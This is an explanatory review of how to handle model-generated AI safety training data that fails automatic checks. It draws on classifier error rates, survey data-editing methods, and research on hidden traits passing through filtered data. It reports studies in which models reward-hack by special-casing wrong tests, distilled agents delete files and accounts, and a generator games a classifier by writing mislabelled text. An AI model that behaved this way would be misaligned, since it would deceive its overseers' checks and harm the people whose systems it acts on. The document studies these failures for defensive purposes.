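# Discarding or repairing model-generated safety data that fails validation

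## What can be done with a generated example that fails its check

Developers use language models to write much of the data for AI safety work. Some of this data trains other models, for instance with sample conversations in which a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones, and some of it tests whether a model behaves that way. Generated examples are cheap to produce but often faulty, so an automatic check accepts or rejects each one. The developer then decides whether to discard the rejected examples, generate new ones, or rewrite them until they pass. National statistical offices face much the same decision with faulty survey answers and have studied the consequences for far longer.

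Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) describe a typical failure in *GR-SAP*. Fine-tuning, the further training that fits a finished model to a narrower job, tends to weaken a model's refusals even when the new data is harmless. To counter this, they wanted to mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data, and they had Meta's Llama 3 write them. When they prompted Llama 3 to repeat a request it had supposedly refused over violence, it produced one from a would-be crime novelist who wanted a murder scene in vivid detail. When they sent that request back as an ordinary query, Llama 3 readily agreed. If that exchange stayed in the dataset, it would teach a model to comply with the kind of request it was meant to refuse. To catch such replies, Fang and colleagues use WildGuard, a safety classifier model that labels text safe or unsafe.

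In most projects, a generator model writes a draft from a prompt, a check accepts or rejects the draft, and the accepted drafts form a dataset that a developer uses to train or score a model. In GR-SAP, the prompts cover 38 topics, from animal abuse to copyright, with 512 candidate requests for each, so every model starts from about 19,500 drafts. Filters remove near-duplicates, off-topic requests, and requests that look garbled or trivial. The model answers the rest, and WildGuard judges the answers. Unsafe answers usually make up less than 10% of the set.

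### Kinds of check, and how they go wrong

The simplest check is a format rule. CuratorKIT, an open-source data pipeline by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), rejects any question-and-answer example that has an empty field or falls outside set length limits, without using a language model. A classifier, which returns a label or a score, takes a little more computation. A model judge takes more still, because it is a general-purpose language model that assesses the example against a rubric, or list of written criteria. An executed test runs the example, such as a program written by a model, and checks whether the outputs are right. Executed tests depend least on judgment, but a refusal can't be tested this way, so safety data relies mostly on classifiers and judges.

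Pipelines tend to run the checks that need the least compute first. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering training data for a model that uses software tools for business tasks. This isn't safety data, but the filtering works the same way. The pipeline drops any attempt with more than 20 tool calls before judging begins. A judge then scores each remaining attempt three times, and the majority decides whether it passes.

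Any of these checks can pass a bad example (a *false accept*) or fail a good one (a *false reject*). The usual term "false positive" is ambiguous, because researchers who test safety classifiers use it for a safe reply that the classifier flags, while those who study rubric judges use it for a bad answer that the judge passes.

In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 safety classifiers on 5,000 exchanges, labelled mainly by a majority vote of three large models. The classifier with the best balance on final replies still passed 10.60% of the unsafe ones and flagged 14.76% of the safe ones. If a generator wrote 1,000 replies and 100 were unsafe, roughly the upper end of what Fang and colleagues saw, a classifier with those error rates would flag 89 of the unsafe replies and 133 of the 900 safe ones. About 60% of the flagged replies would be good examples, and about 11 unsafe replies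 would be among the 778 accepted. Error rates will not be exactly the same on other datasets, but where bad drafts are rare, most of the examples that a check of this quality rejects, and that the developer then discards or rewrites, will be sound.

Checks also differ in whether they more often accept bad examples or reject good ones. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 synthesis of research on noisy checks in model training, finds that rubric judges err mostly by accepting. It cites a weak judge with 10.3% false accepts and 6.8% false rejects on medical rubrics, and 19.8% and 4.4% on science. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a judge agreed with human experts on 234 of 270 replies, missed 26 violations and wrongly flagged 10 replies. The paper reports a miss rate of 9.6%, but that is a share of all 270 replies; the judge missed closer to 13% of the actual violations. The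 judge in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) erred mostly by rejecting, flagging 112 of 678 safe replies and missing only 2 of 177 unsafe ones.

The same classifier's error rates can vary widely with the data it checks. Wu and colleagues found that Google's ShieldGemma flagged far too much safe text. Yet in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the small version of ShieldGemma blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries and only 1.3% of benign ones. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier, blocked as many harmful queries but also 6.4% of benign ones. OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost no benign queries but caught only 46% of harmful ones. Developers therefore have to measure a check's error rates on a sample of the data they plan to use it on.

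Judges make recognisable kinds of mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) includes a case where the rubric required similar software tests to be combined, and the judge identified some combined tests but overlooked the repetitive ones that remained. In another case, the judge failed an answer that correctly described a filter on GitHub, the code-sharing site, because the answer didn't call the filter a necessary safeguard, which the rubric did not require. The murder scene raises a different difficulty, because a classifier that flags it may be applying its policy faithfully, yet one can still doubt whether a scene in a crime novel harms anybody.

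### Hard and soft rules

Survey statisticians distinguish between hard and soft rules for checking returns, and the distinction carries over well to generated examples. De Waal (2008), in *An overview of statistical data editing*, calls a rule hard if every correct record satisfies it. For example, a firm's turnover must equal its profit plus its costs, so a return that breaks this rule contains an error. A soft rule holds for most correct records but not all, such as the rule that a mother should be at least 15 years older than any of her children. A return that breaks this rule is nearly always wrong, but it could be correct, so it is worth reviewing. The United Nations' 1994 handbook, *Statistical Data Editing*, describes software that shows each flagged questionnaire to a reviewer, who can either change the answer or override the flag.

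For generated text, hard rules include requirements that the file be readable and the reply not be blank. A safety classifier's verdict is a soft rule by this definition, since the classifier wrongly flagged about one in seven safe replies in the best-balanced case above. Many pipelines still treat it as a hard rule and fail any example the classifier flags. CuratorKIT is more careful. By default, it accepts text with a toxicity score below 0.1, rejects text above 0.5, and can send text in between to a model judge for a second opinion.

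De Waal points out that a record can pass every rule and still contain errors, and also warns that adding too many soft rules leads to over-editing, which means continuing to correct data after the corrections stop improving the results.

### What to do with the rejects

The developer can *discard* the failing example without replacing it. The safety data released with *ThinkSafe* (2026) contains only refusals and harmless reasoning filtered by Llama Guard. CuratorKIT discards any text that contains a password or access key. Blanking out the key would be easy, but the surrounding words would still teach a model what a leaked credential looks like. Wu and colleagues also discarded items when building a test set. They put 1,993 prompts to four models and kept 5,000 of the 7,972 possible exchanges after dropping those with a missing part.

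To *regenerate* means to draw a new example from the same prompt without using the failed one. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a study with human participants in which the system did this live, hiding any flagged reply and drawing replacements until one passed. Du and colleagues stop after six attempts per task.

To *repair* a failing example is to change it so that it passes. Fang and colleagues keep the risky request and replace the reply by sending the request back to the model with a note that it is harmful and an instruction to refuse. They call this revision, although the new reply isn't based on the failed one. It counts as a repair because the request is part of the example and is kept. CuratorKIT also makes smaller repairs. It replaces real names with invented ones, and when a judge rates an answer as weak, a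 model rewrites the answer using the judge's feedback and the same judge scores it again.

A failing or doubtful example can also *stay in the data with a flag*. Du and colleagues give half marks to an attempt that is correct but poor, and keep it with its averaged score so that anyone training on the data can tell it from a good one. CuratorKIT saves its rejects in a separate file, with a reason for each.

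The developer can also leave the example alone and *correct whatever produced the error*, which might be the prompt, the generator's settings or the check. CuratorKIT sorts rejections into nine types and treats six as recoverable. One type is a sampling temperature set too high, which makes the generator's choice of words too random. If a run's tally shows hundreds of failures of one type, changing a single setting may be more effective than rewriting each example.

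A companion study, *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), compared some of these routes on question-and-answer data. With the largest generator, blind regeneration recovered 34.6% of the rejected examples, while diagnosing each failure and then changing the settings or rewriting the answer accordingly recovered 72.7%. With the smallest generator, the rates were much closer, at 24.9% and 32.5%. The extra examples did not clearly help the models trained on them. For the largest generator, a score for overlap with reference answers was 0.576 after discarding rejected examples, 0.559 after recovering them and 0.573 with no filtering. These differences may be mostly noise, but they give no reason to assume that recovering more examples produces a better model.

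### What "safer" can mean

People who disagree about these options often want different things from the data. Some want fewer harmful examples. Others want the data to cover the situations it was meant to cover, including awkward ones. Others want pass rates and harm scores to be trustworthy measures of quality.

Discarding does well by the first standard because it checks only one draft per request, whereas regeneration creates another chance for an unsafe draft to pass with each new attempt. If a model always replies unsafely to a request and the classifier misses 10.6% of unsafe replies, a single draft passes 10.6% of the time. With up to six drafts, the chance that one passes rises to 1 − 0.894⁶, or about 49%, if the classifier's mistakes are independent. Repair can do better or worse than regeneration, depending on how reliable the rewriter is.

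Discarding does worse on coverage, because it removes the requests that the generator handles badly, which a safety dataset may need most. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 without the flagged examples, 4.99% of its replies to safety test questions were harmful, compared with 0.58% when they rewrote the flagged replies as refusals. For OLMo 2, which was already safer, the figures were nearly the same, at 0.55% and 0.50%. Llama's improvement may not be due to the rewriting alone, because the method also draws formerly unsafe cases and ordinary ones in equal numbers where it can, which gives the repaired set a much larger share of hard requests than a random sample would have. The measure also doesn't penalize needless refusals, so a model that refused every request would score 0%.

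The same experiment is also weak by the third standard, because WildGuard both picked out the replies to rewrite and scored the models at the end. An *independent check*, which plays no part in producing, selecting or repairing the data, would be firmer evidence. Fang and colleagues compared WildGuard with Llama Guard on four models before fine-tuning. The two ranked the models in the same order but disagreed widely on the worst of them, Mistral, at 37.25% harmful against 23.60%. Anyone who cares most about measurement has reason to prefer keeping failures with a flag, since the failure rate then stays visible. After a thorough repair every example passes, so the pass rate no longer measures the generator's performance.

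### How survey offices handle the same problem

Statistical offices call this work data editing. *Le data editing* (Caron, 2025), a guide from France's national statistical institute, explains that raw answers are rarely usable as they arrive. Respondents get questions wrong, on purpose or not, or skip them, and an error by one large firm can shift a published total. Traditionally, a computer listed the rules that each survey return broke. Specialists then contacted the respondent again or compared the return with similar ones, entered corrections and reran the rules, sometimes for several rounds. This is so slow and expensive that, Caron notes, staff cannot get through every doubtful return within a normal budget and deadline.

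Repair involves locating the error and then correcting it, and statistical offices usually keep these steps separate. If turnover does not equal profit plus costs, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, but the rule does not identify which. The Fellegi-Holt method, a well-known procedure for locating errors, looks for the fewest answers that would need to change. The correction step, *imputation*, fills the gap with an estimated value or one borrowed from a similar respondent. Safety checks are weak at locating errors. Wu and colleagues tested whether classifiers that explain their verdicts could identify the offending words in a reply, and the best scored 13.71%, where 100% is a complete match with the evidence. The scoring penalizes paraphrase, so it probably understates what the classifiers can do. Still, a model told to repair a flagged reply often has little information about where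 the fault is.

Unlike a survey answer, generated text usually has no true value behind it. A respondent has an actual age and turnover, and de Waal's test of a correction is whether it brings the record closer to that respondent's true data. When in doubt, the survey office can ask the respondent. For the reply to the crime novelist, there is only a policy about what it should say, and the people who wrote the policy can change it. Question-and-answer data written from a source passage is a partial exception, because a judge can compare the answer with the passage.

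The other difference is that a survey office cannot get a new response at will. It can call the same firm again, at some cost and annoyance, or substitute another firm, but that firm will have different accounts. A generator can produce another draft with very little computation. Fang and colleagues needed about 13 minutes on a single graphics processor to generate and process the safety data for one model. Survey offices never really had the option of regeneration, so their long experience is more relevant to discarding and repair.

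## The case for discarding failures

The simplest and most common policy is to discard every failing example and generate more if the dataset ends up too small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that existing pipelines treat a rejection as final and use their budget to generate new drafts. The policy is common partly because it is convenient, but it also has merits.

Discarding failures leaves only text that the generator wrote, and nobody has to decide what a bad reply should have said. Discarding is also easy to audit. If the developer keeps the rejected examples in a separate file, a reviewer can rerun the check on both files and see whether the results are the same. To audit a repair, the reviewer has to compare two versions of each text, judge whether the change was right, and look for any other changes.

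Discarding also gives the generator no feedback from the check that it could exploit. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* describes an experiment at Apple in which a generator did exploit such feedback. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) built a small classifier that labels users' requests safe or unsafe, and trained it partly on generated examples. To collect difficult cases, they rewarded the generator for examples that the classifier got wrong. The generator soon began writing unsafe text where the prompt called for safe text, and the reverse, because a mislabelled example also counted as a classifier error. This is an extreme case, since reinforcement learning trains a generator to raise its score over many rounds, while most repair loops don't change the generator's weights.

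The last merit of discarding failures is that generated data is easy to replace, which is where it differs most from survey data. Survey statisticians dislike dropping faulty records because one bad answer means losing all the good ones in the same record. If a questionnaire has 20 questions and each answer independently has a 2% chance of failing, dropping every record with a failure removes 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about a third, of the respondents, although nearly all of their answers were fine. This makes the survey's totals less precise. A developer can restore the sample size by running the generator for longer, but more drafts from the same generator don't address statisticians' other worry, that the dropped records differ from the kept ones.

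Losing the discarded examples may matter little. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' recovery steps gave a yield 42% higher than discarding alone but did not clearly help the trained models. With the smallest generator, discarding raised the score for overlap with reference answers from 0.523 to 0.539, and recovering the rejects gave 0.538. Recovery did slightly better with that generator on faithfulness to the source passage, at 0.868 against 0.861. These were question-and-answer examples about contracts, medical abstracts and encyclopedia articles, so the results are weak evidence about rare and difficult safety cases, where a lost example may be harder to replace.

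### What a filter does to the data

A short formula describes what discarding does. Let p(x) be the probability that the generator writes a particular example x, and let a(x) be the probability that the check accepts x. For a fixed rule, a(x) is either 0 or 1. For a model judge that sometimes changes its verdict, it can be anything in between. The probability that the generator writes x and the check then accepts it is p(x)a(x). Adding this up over all possible examples gives the overall acceptance rate, A. The share of x among the accepted examples is therefore

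q(x) = p(x)a(x) / A

or, leaving out the constant, q(x) is proportional to p(x)a(x).

Discarding failures can't add an example that the generator would never write. If the generator's probability of writing x, p(x), is zero, then the probability of x after filtering, q(x), is also zero. Two examples with the same chance of acceptance also keep the same frequency relative to each other. Collecting n accepted examples takes about n/A drafts, where A is the overall acceptance rate.

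In the earlier illustration with Wu and colleagues' error rates, the acceptance rate was 0.778, so a developer needs about 1,286 drafts to get 1,000 accepted replies. The filter cuts the unsafe share from 10% to 1.4%, so about 140 of every 10,000 accepted replies will be unsafe. Generating more drafts makes the dataset larger but doesn't change q.

The formula also shows a weakness. Suppose two generators, with distributions p₁ and p₂, write for the same check. For any example that the check can accept, dividing one formula by the other gives

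q₁(x) / q₂(x) = [p₁(x) / p₂(x)] × (A₂ / A₁)

The term a(x) cancels, so apart from a constant, the accepted examples differ between the two generators exactly as the drafts did. A check can reduce such a difference only by rejecting the examples that show it. If one generator has an unwanted tendency that slightly changes its word choice in every reply, and the check rejects only dangerous content, the tendency passes through unchanged.

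### Discarding the prompt or only its answer

Most safety examples consist of a prompt and an answer, and the effect of filtering on the dataset depends heavily on which of them the developer discards. If the developer discards the prompt along with a failing answer, each prompt's share of the dataset shrinks in proportion to how often its answers fail. If the developer instead keeps the prompt and draws new answers until one passes, the prompts keep their original shares and the filter affects only the answers.

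Suppose that 900 of 1,000 prompts are ordinary, with answers that pass 95% of the time, and 100 are hard, with answers that pass 20% of the time. Discarding whole examples leaves 855 ordinary prompts and 20 hard ones, so the hard share falls from 10% to 2.3%. Regenerating until an answer passes keeps all 100 hard prompts and takes an average of five drafts each. With the limit of six attempts per prompt that Du and colleagues set, about 74 of the 100 would get an accepted answer.

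Regeneration can't help with a prompt that the generator always answers badly, and repeated attempts give bad answers more chances to pass the check by mistake. But for a developer who wants to discard failures and still cover the hard prompts, regenerating the answers is usually better than only discarding them.

Comparisons of discarding with repair don't always include replacement drafts. When Fang and colleagues discarded unsafe replies, they removed the requests too and didn't generate replacements. Discarding still lowered Llama 3's share of harmful replies by one percentage point, from 5.99%, but rewriting did far better. The experiment didn't test whether fresh drafts from Llama 3 would have worked as well as the rewritten refusals. They might rarely have worked for the crime novelist's request, since Llama 3 readily agreed to write the scene.

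### From rejection sampling to safety data

Rejection sampling is a statistical technique for drawing from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. It draws from an easier distribution and rejects some of the draws so that the rest have the right proportions. Researchers who train language models use the name more loosely, for a procedure in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and the developer trains on those that score well.

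Two methods from the early 2020s made this standard practice. RAFT, which Dong and colleagues published in 2023, ranks a model's answers with a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer, and fine-tunes the model on the best ones. ReST-EM, from Singh and colleagues, marks answers in mathematics and programming as right or wrong by comparing them with a known solution or running tests. In both methods, the fine-tuned model writes the next batch of answers and the cycle repeats. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite the two methods as evidence that sampling repeatedly from the same prompt and filtering for quality substantially raises the yield.

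Repeating the cycle also strengthens the filter. In an idealised case, each new model exactly reproduces the distribution of the accepted examples it trained on. After k rounds with the same check, the accepted examples follow a distribution proportional to p(x)a(x)ᵏ. After three rounds, a kind of answer that passes half the time becomes eight times rarer relative to one that always passes. This is useful if the check is right, but good answers that it wrongly rejects half the time become rarer at the same rate.

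Some recent safety projects, such as ThinkSafe, discard failures in a single pass. Ilin and colleagues discard training examples that their classifier keeps getting wrong, on the theory that their labels are probably mistaken. Their training objective separates examples into groups by loss, a measure of how far the classifier's prediction is from the label, and they then remove the group with the highest loss.

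They tested the cleaned classifier on four public datasets. Its F1 score, which balances missed unsafe requests against false alarms, rose on all four, including from 0.49 to 0.59 on ToxicChat and from 0.85 to 0.99 on HarmBench. Its ability to separate safe from unsafe text, measured across all thresholds, fell slightly on two of them. When choosing examples to fine-tune their generator, they also dropped the 20% with the highest loss, a share they picked by rule of thumb. Some of those examples will have had wrong labels, but others may have been correct but unusual, and loss alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

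### Traits that no check detects

The main objection to discarding is that an example can pass a sound check and still teach the wrong thing. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a case of this, which they called *subliminal learning*. They gave a model a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, saying that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. This "teacher" then did unrelated work, such as continuing a list of random numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the original model without the system prompt, on the teacher's output. According to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), students trained on the numbers picked the owl as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

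Cloud and colleagues found that number sequences can pass on harmful traits as well as harmless ones like a preference for owls. When they fine-tuned teachers into broad misalignment, meaning a general tendency towards harmful behaviour, students trained on the teachers' number sequences picked it up, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment with smaller, freely available models. Each teacher wrote 30,000 completions, which the researchers filtered and cut to 10,000. They then trained a simple statistical classifier to tell the panda-loving teacher's numbers from those of an ordinary model. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The student's preference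 was plain enough, but a check looking for the trait in the numbers would have had almost nothing to go on.

The results varied widely. When the researchers used politicians instead of animals, one Qwen student answered "Donald Trump" about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. Traits transferred less well through chess moves than through numbers. Some students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal, and the Ministral model showed almost no effect.

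A theorem proved by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain why filtering fails here. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that, if the student and teacher started from the same model, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. This includes outputs that a check accepts. The theorem doesn't determine how far the student moves or whether its behaviour visibly changes, so it is consistent with results as uneven as van der Weijden and colleagues'.

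Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a LessWrong forum post, reports the effect with LoRA add-ons of every size and when all the weights are trained, given suitable training settings. Many developers use LoRA, so the effect would matter in practice even if LoRA were the cause.

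Generating more data may make things worse. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes a procedure much like the policy in question, in which a teacher writes examples until a fixed number have passed a filter for format and for mentions of the trait. As its title indicates, a larger set of accepted examples can make the hidden trait easier to recover. The formula for q may explain why, since more examples make the overall pattern clearer if each one carries a faint trace of the teacher.

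The traits can be more dangerous than a favourite animal when the models are agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to delete files and accounts whenever it could. They then had it do 400 safe tasks, such as listing directories, and discarded every task record that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "clean". In the three runs with their main model, this filter kept only 64, 245 and 127 of the 400 records, while it kept nearly all the records from comparison teachers.

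The students trained on the remaining records still chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous situations (8.8% to 59.8% across the three runs), compared with 1.2% for the original model. Some of the increase came from training on this kind of record, regardless of the teacher, because students of a harmless teacher also became more destructive when they had to act immediately. That general effect vanished when the agents could look around before acting, but the effect of the deletion-prone teacher remained. In this more realistic setting, 33.9% of its students' attempts permanently destroyed something, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

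Dang and colleagues also found that filtering can create a pattern across the dataset that inspecting records one at a time can miss. Egan and colleagues mention related work by Aden-Ali and others, who found subsets of otherwise benign datasets that pass on a hidden trait. So although discarding adds no new examples, a model can still learn something from the choice of which examples to keep.

### Reward hacking from correct answers

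*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) tested a more ordinary version of the problem, in which the unwanted influence was partly visible in the text. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by writing a special exception for it, a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the task properly. When a system prompt encouraged it to cheat if necessary, the model did so 28% of the time.

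The researchers then built a training set without cheating by regenerating answers and discarding failures. They sampled ten answers per problem, picked an honest one where they could, and discarded any cheating answers that remained. The final set had only 146 examples, so they could check it by hand, and they found two or three cheating answers that the model judge had missed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers, without the system prompt that had encouraged cheating.

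The fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers trained on the same answers but kept the original system prompt, cheating went down, as one would expect. The answers were honest in both cases, but only the second training set included the instruction that had shaped them.

The model's written reasoning probably explains much of this. The check covered only the final program, but in their reasoning, half of the accepted examples mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In several, the model considered writing an exception and then decided against it. Without the system prompt, such reasoning has no apparent cause, and a model trained on it may learn to think about cheating unprompted.

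To test whether this was subliminal learning, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. The effect should have disappeared in these models if it depended only on hidden traces of GPT-4o-mini, but it persisted. GPT-4o cheated more after training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less, but still more than if they had trained with the original prompt. Some of the effect therefore came from the content of the reasoning. A judge that read the reasoning as well as the program could have caught part of it, so this case is less worrying for advocates of discarding than the number sequences.

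The post goes further and says that training on honest answers without the prompt that encouraged cheating produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on cheats alone. A commenter objected that the ordinary training had kept that prompt, so it could teach a model to cheat only when told to. The objection seems right, and the comparison probably exaggerates the result. The post's authors don't think this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today.

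The experiment is still relevant to safety data because developers often use leading prompts to obtain difficult examples. In the notation above, the prompt helps determine p(x). If a developer instructs a generator to behave badly and keeps only the examples where it behaved well, the accepted examples still come from a model that was given that instruction.

### Whether rewriting removes a hidden trait

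If accepted examples can carry hidden traits, repairing failures may be safer than discarding them because a rewrite replaces the words, but that depends on who does the rewriting.

Gisler and colleagues tested rewriting by a model that had the trait. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, and GPT-4.1 nano, with a system prompt saying that it loved dolphins, paraphrased them. A judge scored each paraphrase's faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or below or contained words related to dolphins. A second judge disagreed with the first on only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases.

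A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano fine-tuned on 10,000 paraphrases by a model with a preference for dolphins chose the dolphin as its favourite animal 19.1 points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases by an ordinary GPT-4.1 nano. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. Even when the paraphrased sentences insulted dolphins, the preference for dolphins rose by 18.1 points in the model trained on them, so text that said the opposite still carried the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer in Llama 3.1 with a preference for tigers.

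In these experiments the original sentences had no connection with the trait, and the paraphrasing introduced it. If the generator that wrote a failing example also repairs it, the repair has the same weakness as the draft. Fang and colleagues' method works this way, but the risk is smaller in their case because they fine-tune Llama 3 itself, which already has whatever traits its own writing carries. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, training on paraphrases by the ordinary GPT-4.1 nano did not significantly increase the preference for dolphins or eagles. The danger arises when the generator differs from the student, whether through extra training or, as in Azarbal and colleagues' study, through a different prompt.

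The evidence so far suggests that using a different model as the rewriter may not be safer. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of the same large Qwen model. They trained one to accept a risk of human harm for the sake of a business goal, and the other to avoid that risk. Both versions then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to questions that every version could solve, and used them to train smaller models from other developers and an older Qwen.

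In test scenarios that set a business goal against human safety, students of the harm-avoiding teacher chose the safer option far more often. The small Qwen student chose it 59% of the time when trained by that teacher and 31% when trained by the other. For Granite, an IBM model, the rates were 52% and 28%. Granite has a different base from the teachers, so the effect isn't confined to copies of the same model. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and the choice of teacher didn't consistently change how often students complied with openly harmful requests.

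Tang and Yen then had other models rewrite the teachers' answers before training. The difference between the students remained, and the rewriting model sometimes added a shift of its own. Excluding from training the positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next words, about 2% of the positions in the answers, worked better. The gap between the students shrank from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite and from 27.7 to 19.6 for the small Qwen. Excluding the same number of random positions had no such effect. But this method requires a second teacher with the opposite tendency, and a developer who doesn't know what trait to look for won't have one.

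In one experiment, Dang and colleagues tried a simple repair. Their teacher habitually set file permissions to let anyone read, change or run the file. They replaced every such setting in its transcripts with a restrictive one and trained a student on the result. The student still chose the fully open setting at a rate of 7.7%, compared with 0% for the original model, so correcting every visible fault can leave some of the habit behind. This rate is much lower than the 35.5% they found after discarding, but the tasks, habits and measures all differed, so the figures don't show that repair works better.

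In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, word by word. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that a misaligned teacher could still pass on its misalignment, and that filtering didn't prevent it. Tang and Yen saw a similar transfer when their harm-accepting teacher did the scoring. A check that returns only "accept" or "reject" conveys much less information than a score for every word, which is another reason to limit the check to a verdict.

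Methods that change the training look more promising than filtering or rewriting. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) penalised the student for departing from the original model's predictions, most heavily at the start of training. On mathematics problems, this cut the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points, while accuracy still rose by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without the penalty. Paraphrasing often failed to stop the transfer, but the researchers reworded only the prompts, not the teacher's answers. They also couldn't reliably transmit misalignment with their models, which had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The evidence for hidden transfer is thus much stronger for harmless preferences than for dangerous traits, although a few experiments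 have shown that dangerous traits can transfer too.

A developer can use the penalty without knowing the trait, but the penalty doesn't reveal what the trait is. To find it, Egan and colleagues fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compare how the weights change. The changes due to task skills vary from dataset to dataset, while the trait adds nearly the same change each time. The method isolates this shared change. When the researchers amplified it, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in reply to unrelated prompts. When they subtracted it, the preference faded with little effect on task performance. So far they have tested the method only on animal preferences. It also returns a direction in the weights even when there is no trait, so someone still has to interpret the result.

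None of this favours repair over discarding, because a hidden trait comes from the model that wrote the text, and both policies use model-written text. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each example and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. A developer who only discards failures has one model to test, while a developer who uses a second model to rewrite them has two.

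## The case for repairing with the smallest change

The classic argument against discarding comes from the 1976 paper *A Systematic Approach to Automatic Edit and Imputation*, which the United Nations handbook reprints in full. Fellegi, of Statistics Canada, and Holt, of the University of Southampton, wanted statistical offices to keep a faulty record and change as little of it as possible. They also worked out how a computer could find the smallest change that makes a record pass every edit rule. An edit rule specifies an answer or combination of answers that is unacceptable. De Waal describes their method as the most common approach to locating random errors automatically.

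### Why not drop the record

Fellegi and Holt list five things an office can do with a record that breaks a rule. It can check the record against the paper questionnaire for typing errors, or ask the respondent again. It can have clerks correct the answers according to set rules, or have a computer do so. Or it can drop the record, at least from any analysis that uses the faulty answers.

They would rather go back to the questionnaire or the respondent where time and money allow, because an office should avoid "manufacturing" data. When they can't, they would rather have a computer make the corrections than clerks, because it is fast and applies the rules the same way every time. Clerks' corrections have to go through the computer again, and some will fail again.

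Dropping the record is their last choice because it assumes that the dropped records resemble the ones that passed. It doesn't avoid making up data either. An office that publishes totals, such as the number of married people in a region, can't leave people out, so it gives the remaining records more weight. In effect, this assigns the average answers from the records that passed to everyone whose record failed, whereas a repair might replace only the faulty answer.

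The argument applies fairly well to generated data. A developer who discards failures and generates new examples until the dataset is full is also using accepted examples in place of the rejected ones. The developer may not mind, but this is still a decision about what the missing examples should have looked like.

Fellegi and Holt set three criteria for a good repair:

1. The record should pass every rule after changes to the fewest possible fields (a field is the answer to one question).
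2. The corrected file should keep the frequencies of answers, and preferably of combinations of answers, found in the records that passed.
3. The corrections should follow from the edit rules themselves, without a separate list of instructions.

They treat the first criterion as by far the most important. Following it preserves most of what the respondent said, and if errors are rare, the smallest set of fields that could explain a failure is probably the set that is wrong. The third criterion addresses a problem that arose because offices often wrote their checking and correction rules separately, so a correction that satisfied one check could break another.

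Fellegi and Holt are more cautious about automation than their paper's later reputation might suggest. They say they don't want to tempt offices into replacing observation with a computer's guesses, and they urge each office to study how the changes affect its results.

### One record, worked through

Suppose a census record describes a married 12-year-old who is the spouse of the household head. Under the census office's rules, nobody under 15 can ever have been married, and the head's spouse must be currently married. The record breaks the first rule.

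The office can't fix the record by changing only the marital status, even though that looks like the natural thing to change. "Single" breaks the rule about spouses, and "divorced", "widowed" and "separated" break both rules.

The two written rules together imply another one. Anyone under 15 must be single, and a single person can't be the head's spouse, so nobody under 15 can be the head's spouse. The record broke this rule from the start, although nobody had written it down. Fellegi and Holt express every rule as a forbidden combination of values, which makes the connection easier to see:

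| Rule | Age | Marital status | Relationship to head | This record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No married children | under 15 | ever married | any | fails |
| Spouses are married | any | not now married | spouse | passes |
| No child spouses (implied) | under 15 | any | spouse | fails |

A computer can derive the implied rule from the other two. It picks a field to eliminate, here marital status, and combines the values that the two rules list for it. "Ever married" and "not now married" together cover every status, so at least one rule applies whatever the status is. For the other fields, the computer keeps only the values that both rules have in common, which leaves "under 15" and "spouse".

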